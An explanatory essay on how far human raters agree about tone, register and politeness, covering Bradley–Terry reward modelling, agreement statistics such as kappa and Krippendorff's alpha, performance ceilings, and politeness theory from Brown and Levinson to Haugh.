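# How far people agree on tone and register, and what that lets a reward model learn

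## Tone, register, and what a reward model is asked to learn

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers then train it further on human judgments of its answers. Some of these judgments are about whether an answer is correct or safe, and many are about whether it sounds curt, stiff, chatty or pleasantly warm. Developers use the judgments to give each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and adjust the model to produce answers that score higher. The reward can only be as consistent as the judgments behind it, and people may disagree about how a text sounds, or even judge the same text differently a second time.

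Suppose a user types, "I missed the deadline for my tax return. What do I do?" An assistant could answer, "File now. The penalty grows every month. Pay what you can today and ask for a payment plan for the rest." Or it could answer, "That's a horrible thing to realise, but people sort this out all the time. File now, because the penalty grows every month. Pay what you can today and ask for a payment plan for the rest." Both answers give the same advice, so it is unclear which should get the higher reward. An accountant in a hurry might prefer the first, someone who has lost sleep over the deadline might prefer the second, and many people would have no preference.

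It takes some effort to write pairs of replies that differ only in tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a blunt reply and a warm reply to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply recommends practising the slides a few times and getting some sleep. The warm one recommends a single practice run and choosing the one or two points that matter most. A reader who prefers the warm reply may like its sympathy or may think its advice is better, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

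### Words for how a text sounds

Tone is the attitude a reader hears in a text, toward the reader or the subject. It can be warm, curt, condescending, or bored. The two tax answers differ almost only in tone.

Register is the variety of language that goes with a situation of use, such as a legal notice, a chat message or a lecture. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad describe a register by its situation, the linguistic features common in it, and the function that connects the two. Friends walking to a restaurant often use "I", "you" and questions because they are talking to someone who can answer. A news reporter has no such listener and uses few of them. Similarly, "ok, see ya later" is an ordinary way to end a conversation but would be very strange at the end of a textbook. A single word rarely identifies a register, since conversation and news both contain nouns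 and pronouns, but in different proportions. These features follow from the situation, as when people use more pronouns because they are in a conversation. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) also defines a register by its situation and treats linguistic features only as a help in recognising it.

In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) distinguish register, which depends on the context in which someone is speaking, from dialect, which depends on the speaker's social background. The tax question could come from Glasgow or Lagos and still belong to the register of a quick message to an adviser. They add a third source of variation, the period in which people produce the language. Grieve and colleagues also argue that every language model models some variety of language, even if its developers never decided which. They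 consider the dialogue that ChatGPT models much less diverse and more artificial than everyday English conversation.

Formality, the scale from casual to formal, is one of several ways registers differ. Language teachers often use "register" to mean only this scale, which leaves out the differences between, for example, a lab report and a funeral address, both of which are formal. Politeness means wording things with consideration for the other person. Linguists usually explain it through face, the public self-image a person wants others to respect.

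A message can easily have one of these qualities without the others. "The department notes, once again, your inability to complete an elementary form" is formal and rude. "hey, no rush, but could you send the form over when you get a sec? thanks so much" is casual and polite. The brisk tax answer is curt but, at least to some readers, not impolite.

The word "style" causes the most confusion. Biber and Conrad use it for features that reflect aesthetic preferences, typically those of an author or historical period, rather than features that serve a function. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) similarly defines it as the language habits of a person or group. People who build language models tend to use the word much more loosely. Lambert treats style as closely related to tone or format, and *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer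 in Text* (2021), a survey of methods for rewriting text from one style into another, lists formality and politeness as separate styles. The loose sense suits reward training better, because a person comparing two answers can react to wording, warmth, length and bullet points all at once. A style target is the combination of tone, register and format toward which training pushes a model.

### From comparisons to a reward

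In the classic recipe, as Lambert describes it, developers first fine-tune the model on questions paired with good answers until it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater (anyone who scores or compares texts for a study or for training data) reads a request with two answers and marks the better one. Some forms also record how much better it is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, and reduced each mark to a choice of one answer over the other before training. A rater who found the two tax answers equally good would still have had to pick one, and the record would show a preference.

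The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number. Finally, the main model writes many answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Lambert describes this part of training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so tone is among the main things the reward has to capture.

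Why comparisons, and not marks out of ten? According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to assign each a number, and do it more reliably. The price is that someone has to get from choices back to scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r* and that the raters' choices are a noisy reflection of the scores:

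$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives about 95. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the warm tax answer leads by one point. The penalty is 0.31 if a rater chooses it and 1.31 if a rater chooses the brisk one, and the brisk choice pulls the two scores closer together.

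This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. A reward of 4.2 for the warm tax answer is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another answer's score. The preference labels are relative too. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be poor. A rater could prefer the warm answer to the brisk one and still find it cloying compared with a third that nobody wrote.

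Developers can also choose where the losing answer comes from: the same model, an earlier version of it, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. If the warmer answer in every pair is also the longer one, as in the tax example, the comparisons cannot show whether raters prefer warmth or length.

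### What would make a judgment of tone correct

Developers test a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training, and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. The test treats the rater's choice as ground truth, the standard for marking a prediction right or wrong. In some fields, ground truth can be checked directly. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the examples of a mathematical answer compared with a known solution, a program run against tests and a proof step passed to a proof checker. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. The tax answers raise both kinds of question. Anyone can look up whether the penalty grows every month, but whether "That's a horrible thing to realise" is warm depends on what makes an answer warm, and there are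 at least three possibilities.

On one view, whether an answer is warm depends only on whether its writer meant to convey warmth, however many readers hear it otherwise. The best evidence is usually the writer's own word, which some people supply in advance with tone tags, such as "/j" for joking or "/gen" for genuine at the end of an online message. This standard is hard to apply to text from a language model, because it is unclear whose intention would count. The nearest substitute is an instruction, such as a developer's request that the model answer warmly, but the request doesn't establish that the resulting answer is warm.

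Or an answer might be warm because readers hear it as warm. The claim is then about a population, which has to be named. "First-time filers hear the second answer as warm" is true if enough of them do, with "enough" defined beforehand, and a decent sample of first-time filers could show it to be false. "Accountants hear it as warm" is a separate claim, so one can be true and the other false. Literary critics had a similar dispute in the twentieth century, when the New Critics looked for meaning in the text and reader-response critics, from the 1960s on, looked for it in the reader's experience.

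Hearing an answer as warm and preferring it are separate judgments. Ten raters could all agree that the second tax answer is warmer and still split evenly over which is better. A preference comparison records only which answer each rater prefers, so a split in the choices is not by itself evidence that people hear tone differently.

The remaining candidate is a standard outside both writer and reader, either a written rule or the norm of a community. *Annotation Guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* (2021) contains such a rule for raters of Finnish paraphrases. They flag pairs of utterances that differ notably in register, politeness or tone, such as "Helou gimmat" ("Hey U all girlz") and "Päivää tytöt" ("How do you do girls"). Under a written rule, a judgment is true if the text meets the rule's conditions, whatever anyone feels about it. In practice, deciding whether the conditions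 are met can still depend on a reader's judgment. For example, the Turku rule of thumb is to imagine whether it would be desirable for a machine given one utterance to generate the other.

An unwritten norm is real if members of the community hold one another to it. The survey *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024) observes that in Korea and Japan, using the wrong level of politeness in conversation can violate cultural norms, especially in certain social relationships. A newcomer who uses the wrong level has made a mistake, even if they meant well and the person they addressed doesn't mind.

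Judging one sentence by the three standards can therefore produce three different results. The writer of the second tax answer meant to be kind, an accountant finds it condescending, and the house rules of a tax office forbid staff to comment on a caller's feelings. None of these people is wrong about the facts. The labels in a preference dataset usually mix the last two standards. According to Lambert, the buyer and the data company first agree on detailed written instructions, and the raters then choose with those instructions in mind. The labels therefore reflect the raters' own reactions as readers, influenced to an unknown degree by the instructions.

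### Three senses of "stable"

Whichever standard one picks, it has to stay fixed to serve as a reward, but human preferences change over time. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning developed around rewards that behave like fixed functions, where the same action in the same state always earns the same number.

Preferences about tone might vary between people, so that two readers who see the same tax answers in the same situation disagree. They might also vary over time for one person, who picks the warm answer on Monday and the brisk one a month later. Lambert mentions that a rater's preferences can shift even while they label many examples in a row, though the training treats each label as independent of the last.

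Judgments of tone might also vary across situations, even with the same reader and the same words, and research on register suggests that they would. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* gives the example of high-context cultures, in which people speak more courteously to someone older or of higher rank. Chaves (2021), in *Why should we care about register?*, warns that a chatbot with an unexpected level of formality may frustrate its user or make the exchange awkward. Such variation doesn't necessarily make the judgments unreliable, since "Be warm to a frightened first-time filer and brief with an accountant" could be a steady preference. But the reward model receives only the request and the answer, so it can take the situation into account only as far as the request reveals it, and "I missed the deadline for my tax return" reveals very little about who is asking.

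Different kinds of variation can produce the same figure. Suppose raters choose the warm answer 70 per cent of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a lead of about 0.85 points. Seven in ten raters might always want warmth, while the rest never do. Every rater might waver, picking the warm answer seven times in ten. Or everyone might want warmth when worried and brevity when busy, and seven in ten were worried that day. If each rater sees the pair once and nobody records their state, the data look the same in all three cases.

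## How agreement between raters is measured and turned into a ceiling

Researchers can measure how often raters agree without knowing why they differ. They can use the same labels to estimate a ceiling, which is the best score any predictor could reach against those labels. The ceiling is usually higher than the agreement rate, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as either condescending or fine. Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which their labels match. It doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. Two raters choosing at random would match half the time with two equally likely labels and a third of the time with three, so a scheme with fewer labels tends to produce higher agreement regardless of how carefully the raters work.

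Many agreement coefficients subtract this luck. If $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance, they have the form

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for anything worse. The coefficients differ in what they take chance to be. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. Cohen's kappa assumes that each person guesses at random but keeps to their own habits. One of them used "statement" 30 per cent of the time and the other 40, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.348. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, pools the two people's habits and gives 0.341. Another, called S, treats every label as equally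 likely and gives 0.4.

Cohen's kappa needs two raters who have labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, allows missing labels and can penalise small disagreements less than large ones. Alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Whoever computes it has to decide how much each disagreement counts. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four observers, twelve items and a few missing labels. For the same data, alpha is 0.743 if the labels 1 to 5 are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

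Both kappa and alpha can fall to zero when nearly every item gets the same label. In each of two invented sets of 100 answers, two raters disagree on ten answers. Each rater labels five of those ten "condescending" when the other does not.

| | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "fine" | 90 | 45 |
| Both say "condescending" | 0 | 45 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
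| Agreement expected by chance (kappa) | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the lopsided set, each rater calls 95 answers fine, so by chance they would agree slightly more often than they do. This happens in real studies too. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for one rating, although the raters matched exactly 78.6 per cent of the time and never differed by more than a point. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one rater had given every item the same label.

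Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some researchers respond by reporting Gwet's AC1, which assumes little chance agreement when labels are lopsided. But 0.89 isn't obviously the better figure, because the two raters never labelled the same answer condescending, which leaves no agreed examples for training a model to spot condescension. Kappa can be near zero even when raters seldom disagree. Here it means that the set can't show whether the raters can tell condescending answers from fine ones.

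### Agreement on a scale

Raters may also score warmth from 1 to 5, which calls for other measures. The mean pairwise correlation takes each pair of raters, measures how closely their scores rise and fall together, and averages the results. It needs no separate correction for chance, because unrelated scores correlate at about zero. But it ignores whether one rater scores higher overall than another, so a harsh rater's scores can correlate perfectly with a lenient rater's.

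The intraclass correlation is calculated from all the scores at once. It is the share of their total variation that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or error. This share is the reliability of the scores, the part of the variation that would recur with other raters of the same kind. Chance agreement needs no separate term here either, since random scores add only to the error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists six common versions. They differ in whether they describe a single rater's score or the average of several, and in whether they count a rater's leniency as error.

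If one rater gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 for warmth and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, their exact agreement is zero but their correlation is 1. The intraclass correlation is 1 if the difference in leniency isn't counted as error and 0.67 if it is, and Krippendorff's alpha for evenly spaced numbers is 0.55. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images. Pairs of raters gave the same score to 57.6 per cent of the images on average, and their average kappa, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.531. Fleiss's kappa, which extends Scott's pi to several raters and gives no partial credit, was 0.350 for the same scores.

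A kappa of 0.35 for warmth in one study and a correlation of 0.5 for formality in another would not show that people agree more about formality. Verbal grades such as "moderate" and "substantial" don't make the figures comparable because, as James notes, researchers haven't settled on the thresholds.

### The ceiling for ratings

Suppose every rating is the sum of a part that all raters share and some noise peculiar to the rater. Averaging several raters cancels part of the noise. If two raters' scores correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* raters:

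$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Even a predictor that predicted the shared part exactly would not correlate perfectly with the raters' mean, because averaging leaves some noise. Its correlation would be the square root of the reliability, $\sqrt{R_k}$, which is the ceiling. When *r* is 0.3, the ceiling against one rater is √0.3, or 0.55. With five raters, the reliability is 1.5/2.2 = 0.68 and the ceiling is 0.83. With twenty, the reliability is 6/6.7 = 0.90 and the ceiling is 0.95.

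The ceiling of 0.55 against one rater is well above the 0.3 at which raters correlate with each other. Noise in both raters' scores lowers the correlation between them, while an ideal predictor's correlation with a rater is lowered only by that rater's noise.

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, calculated such a ceiling for judgments of how safe a street looks. People rated 494 street images from 1 to 5, with about seven ratings per image. The researchers randomly split each image's raters into two halves 2,000 times, and the averages of the two halves correlated at 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula raises this to a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings, which makes the ceiling 0.737. Their model reached 0.262, or 35 per cent of the ceiling. They estimated the reliability of a single rating at only 0.138.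 For the same streets and the same kind of people, the ceiling would have been about 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.87 with twenty.

### The ceiling for comparisons

Reward models mostly learn from choices between two answers, where the arithmetic is different. If a share *p* of people prefer answer A, the best prediction of a randomly chosen rater's choice is the more popular answer, which is right with probability max(*p*, 1−*p*). Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability *p*² + (1−*p*)², the chance that both pick A or both pick B. If 70 per cent of people prefer the warm tax answer, the ceiling for that pair of answers is 70 per cent, but two raters agree only 58 per cent of the time.

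Suppose half the pairs in a set split people 95 to 5 and the other half split them 60 to 40. Guessing the majority choice is right 95 per cent of the time on the first half and 60 per cent on the second, so the ceiling for the whole set is 77.5 per cent. Two raters agree on 90.5 per cent of the first half and 52 per cent of the second, or 71.25 per cent overall.

A model that scored 75 per cent on this set would beat human agreement without judging tone any better than people do, because it would only have to name the popular answer most of the time. Raters with a minority taste report it honestly, so they agree with fewer people. The gap between the ceiling and human agreement is widest, at 12.5 points, when three-quarters of people prefer the same answer. There is no gap when everyone agrees or when people split evenly.

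Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated raters to show that a model can agree with raters more than they agree with each other. Two artificial raters labelled items by drawing independently from the same probabilities. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, while they agreed with each other at only 0.16. The model could lose this advantage if the raters relied heavily on information it lacked. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems, from six earlier papers, that scored higher than human agreement.

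Testing a model against a panel's average can make it look better still. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judging scientific figures, an automatic judge scored within one point of the human mean 93.4 per cent of the time, while pairs of humans were within one point of each other 71.5 per cent of the time. The paper warns against calling such a result superhuman, since matching a mean is different from matching a person. The automatic judge in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* likewise had a kappa of 0.729 with the majority of the paper's four human raters, higher than any pair of humans had. With individual raters, its kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the human average of 0.53.

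The agreement rate alone doesn't determine the ceiling. If raters agree 71.25 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 82.6 per cent when every pair splits people in the same proportion, but 71.25 per cent when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. Estimating the ceiling therefore requires either several votes on each pair or an assumption about how the votes vary.

### Three recent calculations

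In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five professional designers compared pairs of AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, one of which was whether the mood and tone matched the brief. The panels were unanimous on 17.3 per cent of pairs, split four to one on 36.1 per cent and three to two on 46.6 per cent. The majority's share of the five votes on each pair averaged 0.741 overall and 0.737 for mood and tone. *TASTE* describes this average as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, and uses it as a ceiling for models.

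But the formula counts the designer's own vote in the majority. On a three-to-two pair it gives a designer a 60 per cent chance of siding with the majority. Without the designer's own vote, each of the three faces a two–two tie, and each of the two faces a three–one majority on the other side. If a tie counts as half, the chance is 30 per cent. Redoing the whole sum this way lowers 0.741 to about 0.60. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model that reached 0.611. Measured against 0.741 it has a long way to go, but measured against 0.60 it is about as good as a single designer. (The comparison is rough, because a majority of four is a slightly different target from a majority of five.)

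With only five votes, a majority can also arise by chance. If the designers voted at random, the same formula would give an average of about 0.69, even though the true ceiling would be 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues calculate a second ceiling of 0.767 by giving a model full marks on unanimous and four-to-one pairs and half marks on three-to-two pairs. They treat any accuracy above 0.78 as a probable sign that test data leaked into training. This threshold is a sensible warning but not a strict limit, because some three-to-two splits reflect a real preference among raters that a good model could predict, and some four-to-one splits are due to chance, which no model could predict.

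Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the designers' disagreement was noise or came from camps with opposed tastes. They looked for cycles, in which the majority prefers design A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random voting would produce a cycle for 21 per cent of briefs, and the panels produced one for 6 to 15 per cent, depending on the criterion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common taste and don't form camps, but a low rate of cycles can't rule out camps. Two camps with firm tastes would produce no cycles, because the larger camp would win every vote.

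Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, made an assumption about the noise instead. They showed pairs of travel plans to experts, three experts per pair, who could choose either plan or neither. Two experts agreed 71.69 per cent of the time. The researchers assume that each pair has a correct answer, that every expert finds it with the same probability *r*, and that mistakes fall evenly on the other options. With *K* options, two experts agree if both are right or both make the same mistake:

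$$A = r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{K-1}$$

With three options, agreement of 71.69 per cent gives an *r* of about 83.9 per cent, which they call the human reliability ceiling. Their scoring system matched the experts 60.29 per cent of the time. Similar algebra converts that match rate into 68.9 per cent agreement with the assumed correct answers, which is 82.1 per cent of the ceiling.

As a check, Qu and colleagues use the same assumptions to predict how often all three experts agree. They predict 59.4 per cent, and the observed rate is 59.0 per cent. This match supports the assumptions less than it seems to, because if the experts never gave three different answers, a pairwise agreement rate of 71.69 per cent would mean that all three agreed 57.5 per cent of the time, whatever caused the disagreement.

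The conversion of 60.29 to 68.9 per cent is also doubtful. The formula applies to agreement with a single expert, but the 60.29 per cent is agreement with the majority of three experts, on pairs where the majority chose one of the plans. A majority is less noisy than one expert. If each expert is right 83.9 per cent of the time and there are only two options, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time, and the correction raises 60.29 per cent only to about 62 per cent.

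A more basic problem is that the conversion counts every minority preference as a mistake. An expert who likes a slower itinerary hasn't misread anything, and neither has the accountant who prefers the brisk tax answer. If people's tastes differ, it is hard to say what the 68.9 per cent measures.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate with fewer votes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines how much this matters for emotion datasets, which often have about three raters per text. The best possible guess about a random rater's label is wrong with probability 1 − max *p*, where max *p* is the share of people who choose the most popular label. The study also uses Fano's inequality, which converts the labels' entropy, a measure of uncertainty, into a minimum error rate. The main results use the exact formula because Fano's bound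 is generally looser.

Nobody knows the true share of people who would give a text each label. If 60 per cent of people hear a text as angry and 40 per cent as sad, three raters will all agree 28 per cent of the time. A researcher who took those three votes at face value would conclude that everyone hears the text the same way. Across a dataset, these errors make the ceiling look too high.

Inoshita corrects for this by using the rest of the dataset to estimate how common each emotion is and which emotions raters tend to confuse, then adjusting the few votes on each text accordingly. Since no single correction is clearly right, Inoshita compares several. Inoshita also tries to separate careless raters' errors from real ambiguity. To avoid counting the same votes twice, the ceiling is built from some of each text's raters and the model is tested on the others.

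The main test uses GoEmotions, a dataset with an average of 3.41 raters per text, and groups the emotions into seven classes. Without a correction for the small number of raters, the votes imply a ceiling of 74.2 per cent accuracy. The strongest correction lowers it to 60.9 per cent. A standard classifier scores 61.2 per cent, which is 13 points below the uncorrected ceiling and about level with the corrected one.

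Depending on the method, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could remove ranges from 0.38 to 1.03. A share above 1 is impossible, and Inoshita reads it as a sign of a faulty ceiling or leaked labels, not superhuman skill. When the settings are varied further, the results support only the claim that the share is at least about 0.33.

### Predicting the average and predicting a person

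Averaging more raters raises the ceiling for predicting their average score, but not for predicting an individual rater's scores. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same 140 samples of speech by language learners. Their mean is so nearly free of noise that an ideal predictor could correlate with it at 0.99. Yet a single rater's scores correlate with the mean at only about 0.6, and with another rater's scores at about 0.4. A model that reproduced the mean perfectly would therefore correlate with a new rater's scores at only about 0.6, even if the mean came from 800 raters.

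*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates two ceilings, one for a typical rater and one for an ideal predictor of the average rating. A chatbot talks to individual users, so a reward model could predict average judgments of warmth almost perfectly and still serve a particular user badly.

The ceiling also changes with the task. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note that finer rating scales reveal more variation than yes-or-no labels, and that scores and pairwise preferences capture related but distinct judgments. Inoshita ties each ceiling to a particular population of raters, their instructions, the context they see and the labels they can choose. Tone therefore has no single ceiling. With the same raters and the same two answers, the ceiling could be near 100 per cent for "Which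 tax answer is warmer?" and near 50 per cent for "Which is better?"

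## Politeness: what the theory says it depends on and how far raters agree

Linguists have a detailed theory of what makes a request polite, and researchers have collected ratings of about 11,000 real requests. According to the theory, the same sentence can be polite or rude depending on who sends it to whom. Two raters who both understand a sentence can therefore disagree about how polite it is if they picture different senders.

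### Face and the weight of a request

Brown and Levinson (1987) based the theory in *Politeness* on a close study of three unrelated languages: Tamil, from south India; Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Chiapas, Mexico; and British and American English. They divide face, or public self-image, into positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the wish to act freely without other people imposing.

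A face-threatening act goes against one of these wishes. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face. A request threatens the hearer's negative face, because it puts pressure on them to do something. Some acts threaten the speaker's own face, as when an apology admits a fault. People can't get through a working day without any such acts, so they have to choose how to perform them. Brown and Levinson describe five options, which a person who needs a report might use like this:

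1. Ask baldly: "Send me the report by five."
2. Use positive politeness, which appeals to the wish to be liked: "You always make these so readable! Can you get us the report by five?"
3. Use negative politeness, which plays down the imposition: "Sorry to chase you, but would you be able to send the report by five?"
4. Go off record, with a hint that both sides can pretend was not a request: "I'm presenting those figures at six and I still haven't seen them."
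5. Say nothing, and do without the report.

The choice depends on how serious the threat is. Brown and Levinson express this as a sum:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

*W* is the weight of the act *x*. *D* is the social distance between the speaker *S* and the hearer *H*, *P* is the power that the hearer has over the speaker, and *R* is how big an imposition their culture considers the act to be. Each is a number on a short scale. The heavier the act, the further down the list a speaker should go. A speaker can also go too far, because an elaborate apology for a tiny request suggests that the request is bigger, or the relationship cooler, than the hearer had thought.

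Suppose four different people send the same message, "Send me the report by five." With invented scores from 1 to 5, the sums might look like this:

| Sender | *D* | *P* | *R* | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend who wants to read it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| The recipient's manager | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Someone the recipient manages | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| A stranger | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

The manager's request is a small imposition because sending reports is part of the recipient's job. The same bald wording is unremarkable at a weight of 5 but rude at 10 or 11.

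The formula looks too simple here. The friend and the manager get the same total for different reasons, and the total doesn't show which of the three numbers made the request light. The difference affects the wording, since a friend could write "send it over, you legend" and most managers could not.

A rater who sees only the sentence has a related problem, since it doesn't show any of the three numbers. Even if two raters have the same standards of politeness, one might picture a manager and call the sentence fine, while the other pictures a stranger and calls it rude.

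### Whether the theory fits every culture

Brown and Levinson claim that "pan-human" principles underlie the varied polite behaviour of different societies. Lim writes in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that the largest group of critics disputed this claim. Mao, for example, drew on work by Matsumoto, Ide and Gu to argue that the theory suits individualist cultures.

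Japanese illustrates the critics' point. A speaker who mentions that today is Saturday normally has to choose between a plain form of the verb (*da*) and a polite one (*desu*). The speaker isn't asking the hearer for anything or criticising anyone, yet the plain form can offend a customer or a senior colleague. Ide called this side of politeness "discernment". The speaker has to recognise the relationship and use the form that goes with it, whether or not there is a threat to soften.

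In the theory, distance and power matter because they make a threat more serious, and it is hard to find a threat in "today is Saturday". This remains a problem even if, as a defender could answer, both factors are already in the formula and predict the verb form fairly well.

In *The discursive challenge to politeness research*, Haugh (2007) raises a similar problem about face, an idea that Brown and Levinson took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Goffman wrote about North American interactions, in which individuals look after their own image. In Japanese, people assessing face and politeness also give weight to the place of a person's group within a social network. Chinese, Japanese and Turkish each have their own everyday notions of face, which may differ from Goffman's.

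Brown and Levinson's defence is that cultures can share principles and still behave differently, because they differ in what they count as distant, powerful or demanding. The linguist Geoffrey Leech also defended a general account, and his posthumous *Politeness: West and East* examines how far such an account applies to other languages, chiefly Russian. But if each culture sets its own values of *D*, *P* and *R*, the formula can't predict whether a sentence will sound rude in Seoul until someone has found out the values there. Raters from two cultures could follow the same principles and still give the sentence different scores.

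### Politeness as a judgment people dispute

In the early 2000s, Gino Eelen, Richard Watts and Sara Mills made a more radical objection. They argued that politeness lies in people's evaluations of one another's behaviour, and that others can dispute any of these evaluations. On this view, no wording is polite in itself. They distinguished first-order politeness, which is what ordinary people perceive and call polite, from second-order politeness, which is politeness as a theory defines it. They wanted researchers to study the first. Eelen complained that earlier researchers had largely ignored how much people's evaluations vary.

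Haugh (2024), in *(Im)politeness as object, (im)politeness as perspective*, gives two examples from recordings of working-class housemates in Australia. In one, Jak wants Gab to make room on the couch, and they exchange bare commands, each with a strong obscenity. This is impolite by textbook standards, but such exchanges are so common in the recordings that Haugh finds it odd to call them impolite. In the other, Jak phones a friend the housemates call Bunger. Jak says hello to whoever answers, asks whether "Jason" would be there, adds "please", and says thank you. Daz, who is listening, laughs and suggests a less formal way to ask, treating Jak's standard polite forms as overdone.

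Brown and Levinson's formula can explain part of this. Jak was speaking to whoever picked up the phone, possibly a near stranger, while Daz may have been thinking of an old friend. If so, each judged the request correctly for a different hearer, which makes it hard to justify giving the request a single score.

*When is an email really offensive?* (Haugh, 2010) describes disputes with higher stakes. In one case, which Locher and Watts took from an online discussion board, a restaurant customer took a fork from an empty table. A waiter then replaced that fork in a way that seemed to reproach the customer for not asking. Some contributors thought the waiter had been impolite, some disagreed, and some blamed the customer.

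In the main case, the University of Auckland dismissed a lecturer in 2007 over an angry email to a student who had asked for more time on an essay. People disagreed over whether the email was merely "intemperate" or was "offensive" and "racist". The New Zealand media leaned towards the milder reading, while the media in the United Arab Emirates, the student's home country, leaned towards the harsher one. Opinions online varied much more. The lecturer got the job back in September 2008.

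Haugh also examines the student's first email, which mostly reads as polite by the standards of Australian universities. Near the end, the student writes that they will appreciate the lecturer's cooperation. This could seem impolite if it refers to the extension, because it takes the lecturer's agreement for granted, but probably not if it refers to the student's questions about the essay. The lecturer's first reply showed no sign of offence.

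Haugh separates two kinds of norm that people rely on when they make such judgments. Empirical norms concern what a person expects to happen, and moral norms concern what the person thinks should happen. An office worker might expect curt emails from the finance department every month and still consider them rude. When raters answer "How polite is this?" on a questionnaire, one might compare the email with what is usual and another with what they think is right.

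The critics' accounts also have weaknesses. Watts defines politeness as behaviour that people perceive as more than they expect. But when researchers ask English speakers what politeness is, they mention friendliness, consideration and respect, which they often expect. In the 2007 paper, Haugh concludes that Watts's supposedly ordinary notion of politeness is hard to reconcile with how ordinary people talk about it. Haugh also cites the complaint that the critics have no clear method for finding out what participants think.

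Dimitrova-Galaczi suggests in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that researchers would resolve part of their disagreement if they clearly separated the commonsense notion of politeness from the theoretical one. Haugh's 2024 paper partly does this. A speaker considers other people's feelings when designing a request, and someone else then judges the result. Haugh treats these as separate layers of evaluation and argues that researchers should study both.

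This seems right, and Brown and Levinson still explain well why people soften requests. But a rater's score belongs to the second layer. The theory can help explain why the score is high or low, but it doesn't make a rater wrong for disagreeing with most others.

### How people judge the same apology

People write in newspapers about emails, and on discussion boards about waiters, because they disagree about them, so these cases can't show how common disagreement is. To measure that, researchers need to ask many people to rate the same material.

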